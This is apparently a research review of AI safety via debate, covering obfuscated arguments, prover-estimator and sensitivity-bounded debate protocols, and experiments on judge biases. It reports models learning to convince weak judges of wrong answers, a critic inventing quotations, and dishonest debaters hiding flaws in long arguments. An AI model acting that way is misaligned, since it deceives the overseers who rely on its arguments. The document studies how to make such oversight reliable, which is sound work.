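| The argument stands | 50 | 0 |
| The argument falls if the judge can't rule out a flaw | 0 | 50 |

Training could make either rule work worse. If the argument stands, debaters who now defend false claims with short arguments will learn to write long ones, and the judge may accept all 100 false claims. If the argument falls, the doubter has no reason to look for real mistakes in a long argument, because it can win by saying there must be one somewhere.

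Choosing a threshold by how bad each kind of mistake would be doesn't solve the problem. Since both kinds of long argument produce the same debate, the judge's probability stays at 50 per cent. Depending on which mistake is worse, the judge will accept all 100 long arguments or reject all 100, and could have done so without listening to any of them.

The rules from dialogue theory don't settle the dispute either. The rule "whoever asserts must prove" requires Alice to support her claim, and she has given a reason for every step. Bob claims that one of her steps is false, and he supports this with his primality test. As far as the judge can tell, both sides have met their burdens. If the judge asks Bob which step he doubts, his only honest answer is that he doubts each of them a little, and a dishonest doubter can give the same answer.

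A verdict of "not shown" would be accurate for such an argument, and safe if the question is whether to run a program. But such verdicts are a poor way to train debaters. Barnes told Filan that the team worried as much about a dishonest debater who could force a draw as about one who could win, because a method that kept producing draws would be unusable.

The judge could avoid the dilemma by having someone check every step. Barnes and Christiano point out that if this is feasible, an elaborate debate isn't needed. Both debaters could write out their whole proofs, and a model trained to imitate a human checker could check them.

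They concluded that if debaters have only polynomial time, a judge can trust them only on problems in the class MA. These problems have complete proofs of manageable length that a randomized polynomial-time checker can verify. This still covers many arguments too long for a person to read. A model might write out a million steps but not 10⁴⁰, and the original theorem was attractive because it reached arguments of that size.

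### Telling the two cases apart

To treat the debaters' silence as evidence that an argument is sound, a judge has to know whether they would have found a mistake if there had been one. An expert may have a good idea of this without being able to justify it. Barnes told Filan that a long argument about mechanics might look suspicious because arguments from energy are usually simpler, but that in quantum physics Barnes would have no idea what a reasonable argument looked like. A judge usually knows less than the debaters, and so has even less to go on than an expert.

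Barnes and Christiano think that experts can often be justifiably 90 per cent confident of an answer, but can much less often write down, in a reasonable time, an argument that shows the answer to be 90 per cent likely and that a layperson can check at every step. An honest debater may therefore be right to distrust an argument and still have nothing to show the judge except its experience.

One way to get better evidence is to test the debater on a similar problem with a known answer. The post *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains how this could work in the factoring case. Bob multiplies two large primes of his choice and asks a fresh copy of Alice, which hasn't seen the debate, whether the product has a factor in a certain range. If she claims to know and gets it wrong, he can prove it, because he chose the factors. The judge then has a reason to doubt that she can tell where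 the factors of RSA-2048 are.

The test works only if Alice can't distinguish Bob's number from the kind that comes up in real debates. If she can, she may admit that she doesn't know the answer for his number but still claim to know it for RSA-2048. For some problems, nobody can make a suitable test. The post describes a puzzle based on a cryptographic hash function, which scrambles its input so thoroughly that producing a puzzle with a known solution is as hard as solving one.

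A reader objected that Alice could answer "I don't know" every time. The reply conceded that this would count against her only if the test and the real problem were similarly difficult, and that nobody had found a useful way to define that similarity.

### How often the problem arises

The discussion below the same post suggests that mild forms of the problem are common. If somebody asks an AI system for the best bridge design, it will give the best one it has found so far, though it may suspect that a longer search would find a better one. An opponent with more time can often find that better design, so the judge can check whether the answer changes when one side gets more time. Factoring is much harder to deal with because a debater either has a factor or has nothing useful to show.

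Another comment there points out that an obfuscated argument has to spread its chance of error over many steps. This is easy with ranges of numbers but may be much harder in other subjects, where a lie can soon lead to contradictions. If so, a judge could be suspicious of arguments in subjects where errors are easy to spread out and more trusting elsewhere.

Barnes returned to the question in a comment on *Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), by Brown-Cohen and Irving. Barnes thought it plausible that the problem would rarely come up in practice, either because obfuscated arguments are hard to write for most claims or because honest debaters can usually find a compact argument that doesn't depend on every detail. One exception would be a model that learned to translate a language without ever seeing a translated sentence. It could translate a sentence correctly without having any short argument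 that the translation is right.

Irving replied that later experiments had been too weak to detect the problem. Jacob Pfau suggested a test in which debaters argue about whether a textbook uses one theorem to prove another. Only the debaters can see the textbook's proof. A dishonest debater could describe a different but valid proof, so the honest one would have to explain which approach is more natural. The test would show how often debaters can find solid support for a judgement that relies on experience.

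Barnes also thought that the honest debaters in the physics experiments might have used the wrong tactics, and could have relied more on independent lines of evidence. An argument that needs 20 independent steps, each 96 per cent likely to be right, has only about a 44 per cent chance of being right throughout. If a debater instead has three independent lines of evidence, each 90 per cent reliable, there is about a 97 per cent chance that at least two are sound. For the puzzle about the pipes, the three lines might be an argument from energy, a calculation of the forces and a measurement.

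An opponent who found one mistake would then damage only one of the three pieces of evidence. But if all three depended on the same misreading of the puzzle, they would fail together. Brown-Cohen and Irving leave open whether a human judge can tell when pieces of evidence are independent.

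## Debate rules that reject arguments too easily overturned

When neither debater can find the flaw in a long argument, the judge can insist on a kind of argument in which flaws are harder to hide. Since 2023, theorists have proposed three sets of debate rules that do this by requiring more of the proponent.

Debate rules can be assessed by two properties. Rules are complete if an honest proponent can win with a true claim whatever the opponent does. They are sound if an honest opponent can defeat a false claim whatever the proponent does. When chance affects the verdict, the judge must accept true claims more than half the time and false claims less than half the time. Repeating the debate then makes the majority verdict more reliable. When an argument is too long for anyone to search for flaws, a rule that accepts unrefuted arguments is not sound, and a rule that rejects them is not complete.

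### Writing out the whole argument

In the simplest protocol in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023), the proponent, Alice, writes out every step of her argument. Bob names one step that he says is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. The judge takes as given the earlier steps that step relies on, because Bob should have named one of those if it was wrong. Alice wins if the step is right, and otherwise Bob wins.

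If Alice's claim is true and she argues correctly, Bob has no wrong step to name. If the claim is false, at least one step must be wrong, and Bob can find it by doing the calculation himself and comparing his steps with hers. In an argument of 100,000 steps, each debater works through all of them and the judge checks one. The 2018 theorem required debaters with unlimited computing power, but here an honest debater needs little more computing power than solving the problem takes.

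This rule stops Alice's trick with RSA-2048, because she would have to show how she ruled out every possible factor, which would take more than 10³⁰⁰ steps.

Some steps depend on judgements that people disagree about. Suppose Alice reviews the research on whether caffeine helps students learn, and leaves out a study because she thinks its method is flawed. She must say how likely a person is to agree, perhaps 75 per cent. If Bob objects, the judge puts the question to a group of people, and Alice wins if the share who agree is close enough to 75 per cent. She therefore can't present a debatable decision as an obvious one.

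Small errors in these probabilities could add up over a long argument. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore require that if every such probability changes by a small amount, the probability of the final answer changes by at most K times as much. The number of human opinions the judge needs grows with K², and even when K is 1, their formula requires about 20 million on the disputed step. Proofs of this kind seldom try to keep such numbers low, so a practical version could probably use far fewer, but the theorem doesn't show how few. The theorem also guarantees the right verdict only 60 per cent of the time, although taking the majority verdict of 101 independent debates would raise that to about 98 per cent.

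The bigger limitation is that Alice must be able to write out the whole argument in a form that people could check given enough time. To defend a large program, she would have to explain how every part of it works.

### Asking the doubter only for probabilities

In 2025 Brown-Cohen and colleagues proposed prover-estimator debate, in which the debaters again examine only part of an argument. Alice, the prover, splits her claim into sub-claims. Bob, the estimator, doesn't have to say which of them is false. He only says how likely each one is, and Alice has to find the mistake in his estimates. The current version works like this:

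1. Alice says whether the main claim is true, and Bob gives the probability that it is. Alice earns a small reward, which is larger the more his estimate favours her answer.
2. Alice says whether Bob's latest estimate is too low, too high or about right.
3. She splits the claim into sub-claims.
4. Bob gives probabilities for the sub-claims, including how likely they are to be true or false together.
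5. The system works out what these probabilities imply for the claim that Alice split. She gains if Bob's earlier estimate was wrong in the direction she named, and loses if it was wrong in the other direction.
6. Alice chooses a sub-claim whose probability she thinks Bob got wrong, and they return to step 2.
7. After the last split, a person judges the sub-claim she chose, and Bob's estimate has to match that verdict.

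Suppose Bob says a hospital pump is 60 per cent likely to be safe, and Alice says this is too low. If his estimates for her sub-claims imply a probability of 90 per cent, she gains 0.3 times the stake for that round. If they imply 50 per cent, she loses 0.1 times the stake.

Suppose Alice splits a false claim into 25 sub-claims that must all be true for the claim to hold. Exactly one is false, and neither debater knows which. Under the 2018 rules Bob had to pick the false one, so he would fail 24 times out of 25. Under the newer rules he can give each sub-claim a probability of 96 per cent and add that exactly one is false, which is consistent with his view that the main claim is false. If Alice picks a sub-claim and says his estimate is too low, she has a 96 per cent chance of gaining 0.04 and a 4 per cent chance of losing 0.96, so on average she gains nothing.

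Bob therefore wins if neither debater can find the flaw. He supports his doubt with numbers, and Alice has the burden of showing that a particular number is wrong. In code review, for example, Bob may suspect that a very long function contains a bug without knowing where. He can give the function a low probability of working, and Alice then has to supply enough tests to make the whole program credible, even if he doubts some of them.

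To show that this works for less tidy arguments, Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that Bob can choose probabilities that Alice can't, on average, tell from the truth. The proof starts with estimates that treat every combination of answers as equally likely. Whenever Alice could exploit these estimates, the proof adjusts them against her, and after a limited number of adjustments she no longer can. Nobody could carry out this procedure, because each adjustment requires the true answers. The theorem shows that a good enough Bob exists, but leaves open whether training would produce him.

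The limit on how much computation Bob needs also grows exponentially with q, the number of sub-claims in a split. It contains a factor of 2³ᑫ, which is 512 for three sub-claims and about a billion for ten. The guarantee is therefore of practical interest only when Alice divides each claim into a few parts.

### When small errors matter too much

An honest Alice can be sure of winning only if her argument is stable. A split is ρ-stable if, whenever each sub-claim's answer has at most a probability ε of being wrong,

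P(the answer to the main claim is wrong) ≤ ρ × ε.

A low ρ means that small doubts about the sub-claims lead to only a small doubt about the main claim. If 99 sub-claims must all be true and each has a 1 per cent chance of being wrong, the main claim could have a 99 per cent chance of being wrong, so ρ is 99.

Without stability, Bob could deny a true claim by being slightly wrong about many sub-claims, and Alice would never find an error large enough to be worth exposing. Raising the stakes prevents this when the argument is stable. Suppose ρ is 4, there are three splits, and each stake is four times the one before. Bob's first estimate of a true claim is too low by 0.8, so Alice loses 0.8 at a stake of 1. To stay consistent, he must be wrong by at least 0.2 about some sub-claim, then at least 0.05, then at least 0.0125. The stake has reached 256 when a person judges the last sub-claim, so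 he loses 3.2 even if his error is only 0.0125. If he tells the truth earlier to avoid this, he contradicts his previous estimate and is penalised for that instead.

The first version of the paper had an error in its main theorem because of how it defined stability. Three authors who joined later found and fixed the error, and the corrected version appeared in July 2026. It defines stability by limiting changes in each sub-claim's overall probability, whereas the first version limited changes in its conditional probability given the answers to earlier sub-claims.

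The difference matters when errors tend to occur together. Suppose Alice says that 66 of 99 studies support her claim, and each of the 66 has a 5 per cent chance of not really supporting it. If that chance stays at 5 per cent whatever the earlier studies turn out to show, the probability that enough of them are wrong to overturn the majority is less than one in a million. But if many of the studies can share one mistake, that probability could be as high as 19 per cent. The new definition requires the argument to withstand the possibility of shared mistakes.

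Soundness doesn't depend on stability. Bob can still win if Alice offers an unstable argument for a false claim, so the rules err on the side of safety. But the guarantee holds only on average over many questions. Bob's winning strategy may also depend on Alice's, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues recommend that developers train Bob several times for each time they train Alice.

### Objecting that an argument is too sensitive

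*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun, Chen and Brown-Cohen, October 2026) presents a simpler protocol. Before the debate, everyone agrees on a rule for combining answers, such as "the claim is true if most of the sub-claims are". They also agree on a sensitivity limit, again called ρ, and the number of levels, d.

1. Alice splits her claim into sub-claims and says which are true. She loses at once if her answers don't imply her main claim.
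2. Bob calculates how easily errors in those answers would overturn the claim. If the result is above ρ, Alice loses at once.
3. Otherwise Bob picks a sub-claim at random, with probabilities that come from the same calculation. Alice has to defend her answer to it in the next round.
4. After d rounds, a person judges the sub-claim that is left, and Alice wins if her answer to it was right.

Suppose Alice says that two-thirds of the published studies support her claim, when at most half do. She has then wrongly counted at least a sixth of all the studies as support. Even if Bob knows nothing about the subject, he can pick at random one of the studies she counted, and the chance that it doesn't support her claim is at least (1/6) ÷ (2/3) = 1/4.

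If Alice instead says that 50 of 99 studies support her, a single false answer would overturn the majority. Bob would have only one chance in 50 of picking it. Under the new rules he doesn't have to look for it, because he can win by showing that her argument is too sensitive.

### Measuring sensitivity

The measure that Bob calculates is called fractional block sensitivity. A sensitive block is a set of answers that would change the result if they were all wrong. To calculate the measure, Bob gives each sensitive block B a weight w(B) of zero or more. The weights of all the blocks that contain any one answer may add up to at most 1. The fractional block sensitivity is the largest total he can reach:

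max Σ w(B), with Σ w(B) ≤ 1 over the blocks containing each answer i.

A high total means there are many separate ways to overturn the claim, so it is hard to find errors by checking only a few answers.

The dual is a second calculation that always gives the same number. Bob now gives each answer i a weight t(i) of zero or more. The weights in every sensitive block must add up to at least 1, and he makes the total as small as he can:

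min Σ t(i), with Σ t(i) ≥ 1 over the answers in each sensitive block B.

He then picks answer i with probability t(i) divided by the total, so he is more likely to check answers that matter more.

Alice says, for example, that three studies all support her claim, and the majority decides. Any two wrong answers would overturn the result, so each pair of studies is a sensitive block. Bob can give each pair a weight of ½, for a total of 1.5. Each study belongs to two pairs, whose weights add up to the limit of 1. In the dual, he gives each study a weight of ½, so every pair adds up to 1 and the total is again 1.5. He then picks one study to check, each with probability one-third. If Alice is lying about the majority, he finds a false answer with probability at least 1/1.5, or two-thirds. Counting directly gives the same bound, because at least two of the three answers must then be false.

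The weights also save work. When Alice says that 66 of 99 studies support her, Bob gives no weight to the 33 that she doesn't rely on. If her claim is false, at least 17 of the 66 must be wrong. Bob needs 11 random checks among the 66 for a 95 per cent chance of finding a wrong one, compared with 16 if he picks from all 99.

### Why a false claim gets caught

Suppose Alice's main claim is false, but her split has passed both tests. Let B be the set of sub-claims that she answered wrongly. If she had answered them all correctly, the agreed rule would have given the right answer to the main claim. Correcting the answers in B therefore changes the result, which means that B is a sensitive block. Its weights add up to at least 1, and all the weights together add up to at most ρ, so

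P(Bob picks a false answer) = (weights in B) / (all the weights) ≥ 1/ρ.

When he picks another false answer, Alice defends it in the next round, and the same reasoning applies. After d rounds, a person judges the answer she is defending, and the chance that it is false is at least 1/ρᵈ. If she fails one of the tests before then, she loses sooner.

With a sensitivity of 4 and three levels, each run of the debate has at least a 1/64 chance of catching her. The chance of catching her at least once in m runs is at least 1 − (63/64)ᵐ, which passes 95 per cent at 191 runs. Each run ends with one human judgement, so this takes 191 judgements. If each claim had 99 sub-claims, a full search would need 99³ = 970,299.

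The table gives the figures for other arguments with three levels and 99 sub-claims in each split, assuming Alice has told as few lies as she can.

| What Alice says in each split | Sensitivity | Chance of catching her in one run | Runs for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 99 support the claim, and the majority decides | 1.98 | About 1 in 8 | 22 |
| Two-thirds support it, and the majority decides | About 4 | 1 in 64 | 191 |
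| 50 support it, and the majority decides | 50 | 1 in 125,000 | About 374,000 |
| All 99 support it, and all 99 must be right | 99 | 1 in 970,299 | About 2.9 million |

In the last case random checks take more work than simply checking everything once.

A limit on sensitivity must be combined with a limit on the number of levels. Otherwise, Alice could split a chain of 1,024 steps into halves, then quarters, and so on. Each split has a sensitivity of only 2, because both halves must be right, so it would pass a limit of 4. But she needs ten levels to reach single steps, and Bob's chance of reaching a lone wrong step is 1/2¹⁰, or one in 1,024. If the limits are a sensitivity of 4 and three levels, an argument whose every step must hold can have at most 64 final steps, while one that relies on solid majorities can have 970,299.

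These rules give firmer guarantees than prover-estimator debate. They apply to each question separately, and neither debater needs to know the other's strategy, because honesty is the best strategy whatever the other does. Bob's task is also much simpler, and closer to auditing than to debating. For a rule such as majority voting, an ordinary computer program could do the calculation and the random draw.

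### What the proof takes for granted

A single loss shows that Alice answered wrongly only if the judge always rules correctly on the final sub-claims, since an honest Alice then wins every run. If the judge wrongly rejects 1 per cent of her correct answers, an honest Alice has only about a 15 per cent chance of getting through 191 runs without a loss. The judge could instead count losses and fail Alice if she reaches 15. With a 1 per cent error rate in both directions, about 900 runs would then be enough to tell an honest Alice from a dishonest one with 95 per cent reliability.

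The sub-claims also have to settle the main claim. A dishonest Alice might choose 99 favourable studies and leave out 200 others. The protocol lets the judge reject a bad split, and the theory assumes that people can easily recognise one. That assumption seems optimistic when the judge doesn't know the subject, so it would be safer to let Bob propose studies for the list before Alice says what they show.

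### Why other rules can't do much better

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* also proves that, under certain assumptions, no other rules could avoid most of this checking. Suppose every split in an argument has a sensitivity of at least ρ. Then any checking method that asks human judges at most m questions will accept some false version of the argument almost as often as the true one, with the two acceptance rates differing by at most m/ρᵈ.

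With a sensitivity of 4 and three levels, a method that always accepts true claims and rejects false ones 95 per cent of the time therefore needs at least 61 questions (0.95 × 64 = 60.8). The protocol uses 191 runs, about three times as many. For the argument based on 50 studies out of 99, such a method needs at least 118,750 questions.

The proof depends on how often a method checks the answer to each final question when the argument is true. High sensitivity means that there are many ways to overturn the argument, so at least one of them involves only answers that the method seldom checks. If people would have answered those questions differently, the main claim would be false, but the method would usually get the same answers as before and reach the same verdict. This holds even if Bob is honest, helps the judge and can see the whole argument.

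The proof treats human judgement as a black box, so the only way to learn what people think is to ask them one question at a time. It also assumes that the final questions are all different. If answers follow a known pattern, a method can sometimes do better. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) considers answers that follow a low-degree polynomial, such as a straight line. Two different straight lines meet at most once, so somebody who replaces one with the other will be wrong nearly everywhere, and one random check will usually show it. Chen and colleagues have databases in mind, which a programmer can convert into this form, but human opinions seem much less likely to follow an equation.

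Chen and colleagues want to remove the second debater because debate assumes that the two AI systems are equally able and that one of them is truthful. They show that a single system can prove a result to a judge who makes only a few checks, if a small share of wrong human answers would not change the result. They suggest making arguments less sensitive to wrong answers by rephrasing questions or asking several people and taking the majority. But the calculation must be specified exactly in advance, and their method has the same difficulty with fragile arguments. If the result depends on every answer being right, the judge may have to check them all.

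### True claims that lose

The drawback of these rules is that an honest proponent loses if she can defend a true claim only with a fragile argument. If exactly 50 of 99 studies support a drug, then most of them do, but Alice can't defend that claim under a low sensitivity limit. She would do better to say that between 40 and 60 per cent support it. At least ten answers would have to be wrong to overturn that claim, and its sensitivity is about 9.5 instead of 50, which is within a limit of 10 but not a limit of 4.

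This pressure to make weaker claims is useful when the evidence is mixed. It doesn't help with a mathematical proof, since one bad step invalidates the proof. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could put the mathematical parts of an argument into Lean and use debate for the rest. This seems sensible for the many arguments that combine calculations with uncertain evidence. But it leaves out long chains of reasoning about law or history, which can't be put into Lean and may still depend on every step.

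The judge also learns less when Alice loses than when she wins. If she loses because her argument is too sensitive, the judge should rule her claim "not shown". She would still lose the point in training, which gives her a reason to look for evidence that is harder to overturn, and to give up the claim if there isn't any.

### Objections to prover-estimator debate

When Brown-Cohen and Irving presented the first version of prover-estimator debate online in June 2025, Beth Barnes praised the mathematics but thought the phrase "avoiding obfuscation" in the paper's title was a bit misleading. Barnes pointed out that the stability requirement excludes proofs in which every step must be right, and that the protocol doesn't solve the original examples of obfuscated arguments. Barnes thought completeness had always been the hard part. A judge can easily get soundness by ignoring every argument that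 might be obfuscated, but the aim was to recognise the honest ones among them.

Jacob Pfau replied that many people who knew about the problem should still change their minds, because they hadn't realised that it need only affect completeness. Both points seem fair. Unlike the 2018 rules, the protocol gives a dishonest debater no reward for hiding a flaw that neither side can find. But the physics debaters of 2019 would still lose with their honest arguments unless they found more stable ones.

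Barnes hoped for a protocol that could distinguish long arguments where the debaters would quickly notice which branch contained a mistake from those where they would have no idea. The October protocol doesn't attempt this. Bob checks both kinds at random, without using his knowledge of the subject. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* suggests using that knowledge as one possible way to overcome the limit on sensitive arguments.

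A reader called Gurkenglas asked what happens if Alice knows where the flaw is and Bob doesn't. Irving answered that the theory assumes two similar systems, and that Bob should be able to see Alice's reasoning or the information she had. If she were a much stronger model, she could make arguments he couldn't defend against. This objection is weaker against the October protocol, because Bob's random choice works just as well when Alice knows exactly which of her answers are false.

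Charlie Steiner asked about human bias. If people tend to believe claims that sound positive, Alice can word her false sub-claims positively and steer the debate to them. Irving agreed this was a big issue and gave automated safety research as an example, because people love to be optimistic about new safety schemes. None of the three protocols removes the problem. They help a judge reach the verdict that a very long human review would reach, so if people would make the same mistake throughout that review, the debate will usually reproduce it.

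### Tests with real models

Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, describe what they believe is the first complete attempt to train language models with prover-estimator debate. They used questions from QuALITY, a multiple-choice reading test with passages of several thousand words. Two copies of a one-billion-parameter Llama model played the prover and the estimator. Larger commercial models judged the final sub-claims several times and took a majority vote.

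Guan and Hou trained the estimator after every batch of debates and the prover after every fifth batch. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60 per cent. The prover's average reward was mostly negative, and it behaved almost the same as the original model. Versions with three and eight billion parameters did no better, even though the larger one was trained for 120 rounds over four days.

A transcript from the three-billion-parameter model suggests why. The prover's sub-claims had little to do with the claims they were supposed to support, and the estimator gave nearly everything a probability close to 50 per cent. If the prover can't split a claim sensibly, the estimator has nothing useful to assess, and the judge's verdict on the last sub-claim is then weak evidence about the first claim.

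Guan and Hou conclude that rewards which favour honesty in theory may not produce it in practice. They also conclude that the small size of their models was not the only reason their training failed, but their evidence for this is weak because all the models they trained were far less capable than current ones. They acknowledge that their debates were shallow and that they did not test arguments with deliberately hidden flaws. The experiment therefore shows that this training failed with small models, but not whether the protocol can defeat an obfuscated argument.

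They recommend fixing the parts separately before training both debaters together. A developer would first check that the final verdicts are reliable, then collect sub-claims that support the claims above them, and train the estimator on those until its probabilities are accurate. The prover would start learning to beat the estimator only after that, and tests with hidden flaws would come last.

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* contains no experiments, but its protocol may be easier to test than one in which the opponent must learn to estimate probabilities. A researcher could plant false answers in arguments of known sensitivity and see whether random checks catch them as often as the theorem predicts. It would be harder to measure how often a capable model that knows a claim is true can find a stable argument for it. For such experiments, Barnes recommends well-trained human judges and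 a high standard of success, such as getting the right answer very reliably, rather than a small but statistically significant gain over another method.

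## Testing how a model judge applies the burden of proof

A judge's habits can put the burden of proof on a different side of a debate than the rules do. If a judge tends to believe whoever speaks first, the second speaker has to prove more than the rules require. A preference for long answers or a readiness to accept unsupported claims also creates a burden that isn't in the rules. Experiments on AI debate usually measure how often the judge picks the right answer, but some also reveal errors like these.

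### Debate compared with a single adviser

The usual baseline for debate is consultancy, in which one adviser argues for an answer, right or wrong, and the judge decides whether to believe it. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) compared the two, using people in every role. The debaters could read a long story, while the judges saw only the excerpts the debaters chose. According to a talk about the study, *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, judges eventually reached about 84 per cent accuracy with debate, roughly ten percentage points more than with consultancy. Judges could leave their confidence at 50 per cent if the better debater hadn't made a complete case. Even so, they were confidently wrong on 6 or 7 per cent of the questions.

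In 2024 Akbir Khan and colleagues ran similar tests with language models as debaters. Judges became more accurate as the debaters became better at winning, according to the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*. But with consultancy, judges agreed more often with stronger advisers and so became less accurate, according to *Confirmation bias* (2025). *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) tested weak language models as judges. When the debaters had a text that the judges lacked, the judges did better with debate than by answering the question directly, but the results were mixed when everyone had the same information.

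Newer experiments with human judges also favour debate. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), debate raised people's accuracy about COVID-19 claims by 6.9 percentage points, while consultancy lowered it by 1.3. The human judges in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* improved from 41 to 58 per cent after reading a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5. Those who questioned a single adviser went from 51 to 49 per cent, a change that could easily be due to chance.

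Whether debate helps a language model judge depends on which models are paired. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), a strong model solved programming problems or visual puzzles and a weaker one judged the answer, either with a critic (debate) or without one (consultancy). The critic was free to agree with the answer. Debate beat consultancy for three of five pairs of models, mainly because the judges accepted wrong answers 7 to 10 percentage points less often. Without a critic, the judges accepted both right and wrong answers more readily. In effect, the solver's claim stood unless the judge could refute it alone.

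In the two pairs that gained nothing, the critic was no better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. These judges also did less of their own checking after hearing a critic. Elasky and colleagues read a sample of the judges' explanations and found that gpt-oss-20B had checked the answer itself in 82 per cent of its correct verdicts after consultancy. After a debate, it summarised the disagreement instead of settling it, and had checked the answer in only 31 per cent of its correct verdicts.

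Training puts more pressure on a judge. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, rewarded a model for convincing a weaker model, the judge, that its answers to mathematics problems were right. When the model argued alone, it soon learned to convince the judge of wrong answers. When a second copy criticised each solution, the judge stayed reliable for much longer. The model's best accuracy was 74.7 per cent with a critic and 72.6 per cent without one, compared with 77.3 per cent for a model trained on the correct answers. The gain at the peak is small, but with a critic accuracy held up afterwards instead of falling. This matters because a developer who doesn't know the right answers couldn't tell when to stop training.

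### Beliefs the judge brings along

A judge who already believes one side gives it a presumption that is not in the rules. *Humans Correct Their Judgments* tested this by writing a true or false general belief into a model judge's instructions, such as the false belief that supersonic aircraft have never existed. The judge then chose between two more specific claims, one of which fitted the false belief, once before reading a debate about them and once after.

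| Model judge | Belief in its instructions | Right before the debate | Right after the debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | True | 91% | 93% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | False | 13% | 8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | False | 4% | 20% |

A presumption should give way to good evidence, but Claude Sonnet 4's false belief became slightly stronger after the debate. The model may have been following its instructions without weighing the evidence, so the test may exaggerate how firmly a model holds its own beliefs. Early impressions also lasted among the language models that played jurors in *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?* (2026).

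The human judges' confidence only partly indicated how well they had applied a standard of proof. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, 61 per cent of the verdicts people gave after a debate were right. Of the verdicts given with at least 75 per cent confidence, 74 per cent were right. Requiring 85 per cent confidence raised accuracy only to 75 per cent and excluded all but 28 per cent of the verdicts. So a designer who wants claims to be 85 per cent likely to be true can't achieve this by requiring such judges to be 85 per cent confident.

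### Speaking order, length and confident tone

Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, tested several hidden burdens on people. Each of 369 participants read one debate between language models about who committed a crime in a detective story. In most of the debates, one side used a persuasive trick, such as returning to facts it had presented early, reasoning badly, using jargon or speaking at length. The tricks moved verdicts towards the side that used them by 8.6 percentage points on average, whether or not that side was right.

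This may overstate the effect of ordinary rhetoric, because Liu and colleagues kept only tricks that had already swayed at least one language model. They also couldn't establish an effect for any single trick. Length had the largest estimated effect, at 11 points, but the longer speeches also contained an extra supporting reason, so a judge that found them more convincing wasn't necessarily wrong.

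Judges were right 63 per cent of the time when the true side spoke first and 41 per cent when it spoke second. There were only four stories, and the true side spoke first in the same two throughout, so the gap could mean either that the second speaker faced a heavy burden or that those two stories were easier. To separate the two explanations, a researcher would have to show the same debate in both orders.

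Order also mattered in other experiments with language models. In *When Order Matters* (2026), where models discuss a question in turn and the majority answer wins, a strong model had 21 percentage points more influence when it spoke first than when it spoke last. *Can LLMs Judge Debates?* (2025) asked models to rank the arguments in online debates and found that an argument's length and position affected how well the models did. Worked examples and step-by-step instructions reduced both effects.

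Model judges may favour length even more than people do. *MTalk-Bench* (2025), which compares spoken answers, reports a preference for longer ones of 17.3 per cent for models and 12.9 per cent for people. Length can largely decide a debate. When Kenton and colleagues set no limit on the critic's length, its criticisms grew longer and it won on almost every problem. A limit of up to 150 words restored the balance but left the critic less room to explain a subtle error.

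A confident tone is a poor sign that a debater is right. In *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, Prasad and Nguyen (2025) had ten models debate public policy and state privately how likely they were to win. Their average estimate rose from 73 per cent after the first speech to 83 per cent after the last. In 62 per cent of the debates, both sides finished with estimates of 75 per cent or more. If the debaters had sounded as confident as their estimates, the judge would have learned almost nothing from their tone.

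It is less clear whether such a tone wins debates. In *This House Debates AI* (2026), people rated a language model above human experts for confidence and clarity but no higher for evidence, and it won only 51 per cent of its debates. That suggests the raters weren't simply rewarding confidence, though a proper test would change only the tone.

### Unsupported and unanswered claims

In the one-sided training by Kenton and colleagues, the judge increasingly accepted claims without justification. In one problem, a boss delivers nine letters in order during the day, and a secretary always types the letter on top of the pile. Letter 8 has been typed by lunch, and the task is to find how many typing orders are possible for the afternoon.

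The solver argued that each of letters 1 to 7 might or might not still be in the pile, which gives 2⁷ = 128 possibilities. It assumed that the secretary would type letter 9 first after lunch. But letter 9 might already be finished, or it might arrive after some of the others have been typed. If k of the first seven letters remain, there are k + 2 possibilities for letter 9, and adding these up over every possible pile gives 704. The judge repeated the solver's assumption as if it were established and declared 128 correct.

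The judge's instructions included a rule about the burden of proof. A solver could use standard undergraduate facts without proving them, but an answer that relied on an advanced result had to include a proof of that result. The rule didn't cover ordinary assumptions like the one about letter 9. Since every judge worked under the same rule, the experiment can't show how much difference the rule made.

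Elasky and colleagues provide some indirect evidence about how judges treat unanswered points. When they removed the rebuttals from their debates, the judges in the three successful pairs reached the same verdict 94 to 99 per cent of the time. If the judges had treated an unanswered criticism as conceded, removing the solver's replies should have changed more verdicts. But these judges usually checked criticisms themselves, so they had little need of the replies.

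A weaker judge may be more easily misled when a claim goes unanswered. Kenton and colleagues also used a judge that could not reason before answering and had to explain its verdict in fewer than fifty words. The critic learned to invent quotations from the solver's work, and the judge often believed them. Letting the solver reply made the judge more reliable, although the replies were full of capital letters and accusations.

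In their rules, Prasad and Nguyen gave each side an explicit burden of proof and told the AI judges to keep track of points that a debater had dropped. They designed the debates to study the debaters' confidence and used the same instructions in all of them.

### Can the judge say "not enough evidence"?

A burden of proof decides the outcome only after the judge has found a claim unproved, so if a judge picks a winner on the merits every time, it makes no difference who had the burden. *Challenges for Generative AI in Legal Reasoning* (2025) warns that an AI system would undermine fair procedure if it ruled on thin evidence instead of recognising that a fact is unproved.

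*Cherry-pick Override* (Xu, 2026) tested this in fact-checking, where a model compares a claim with evidence people have already collected. The model could answer that the evidence supports the claim, refutes it, conflicts or is insufficient. Four recent models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, gave a definite answer to 21 to 48 per cent of the claims whose evidence was labelled as conflicting, and to 9 to 29 per cent of those whose evidence was labelled as insufficient. Only 35 claims had the second label.

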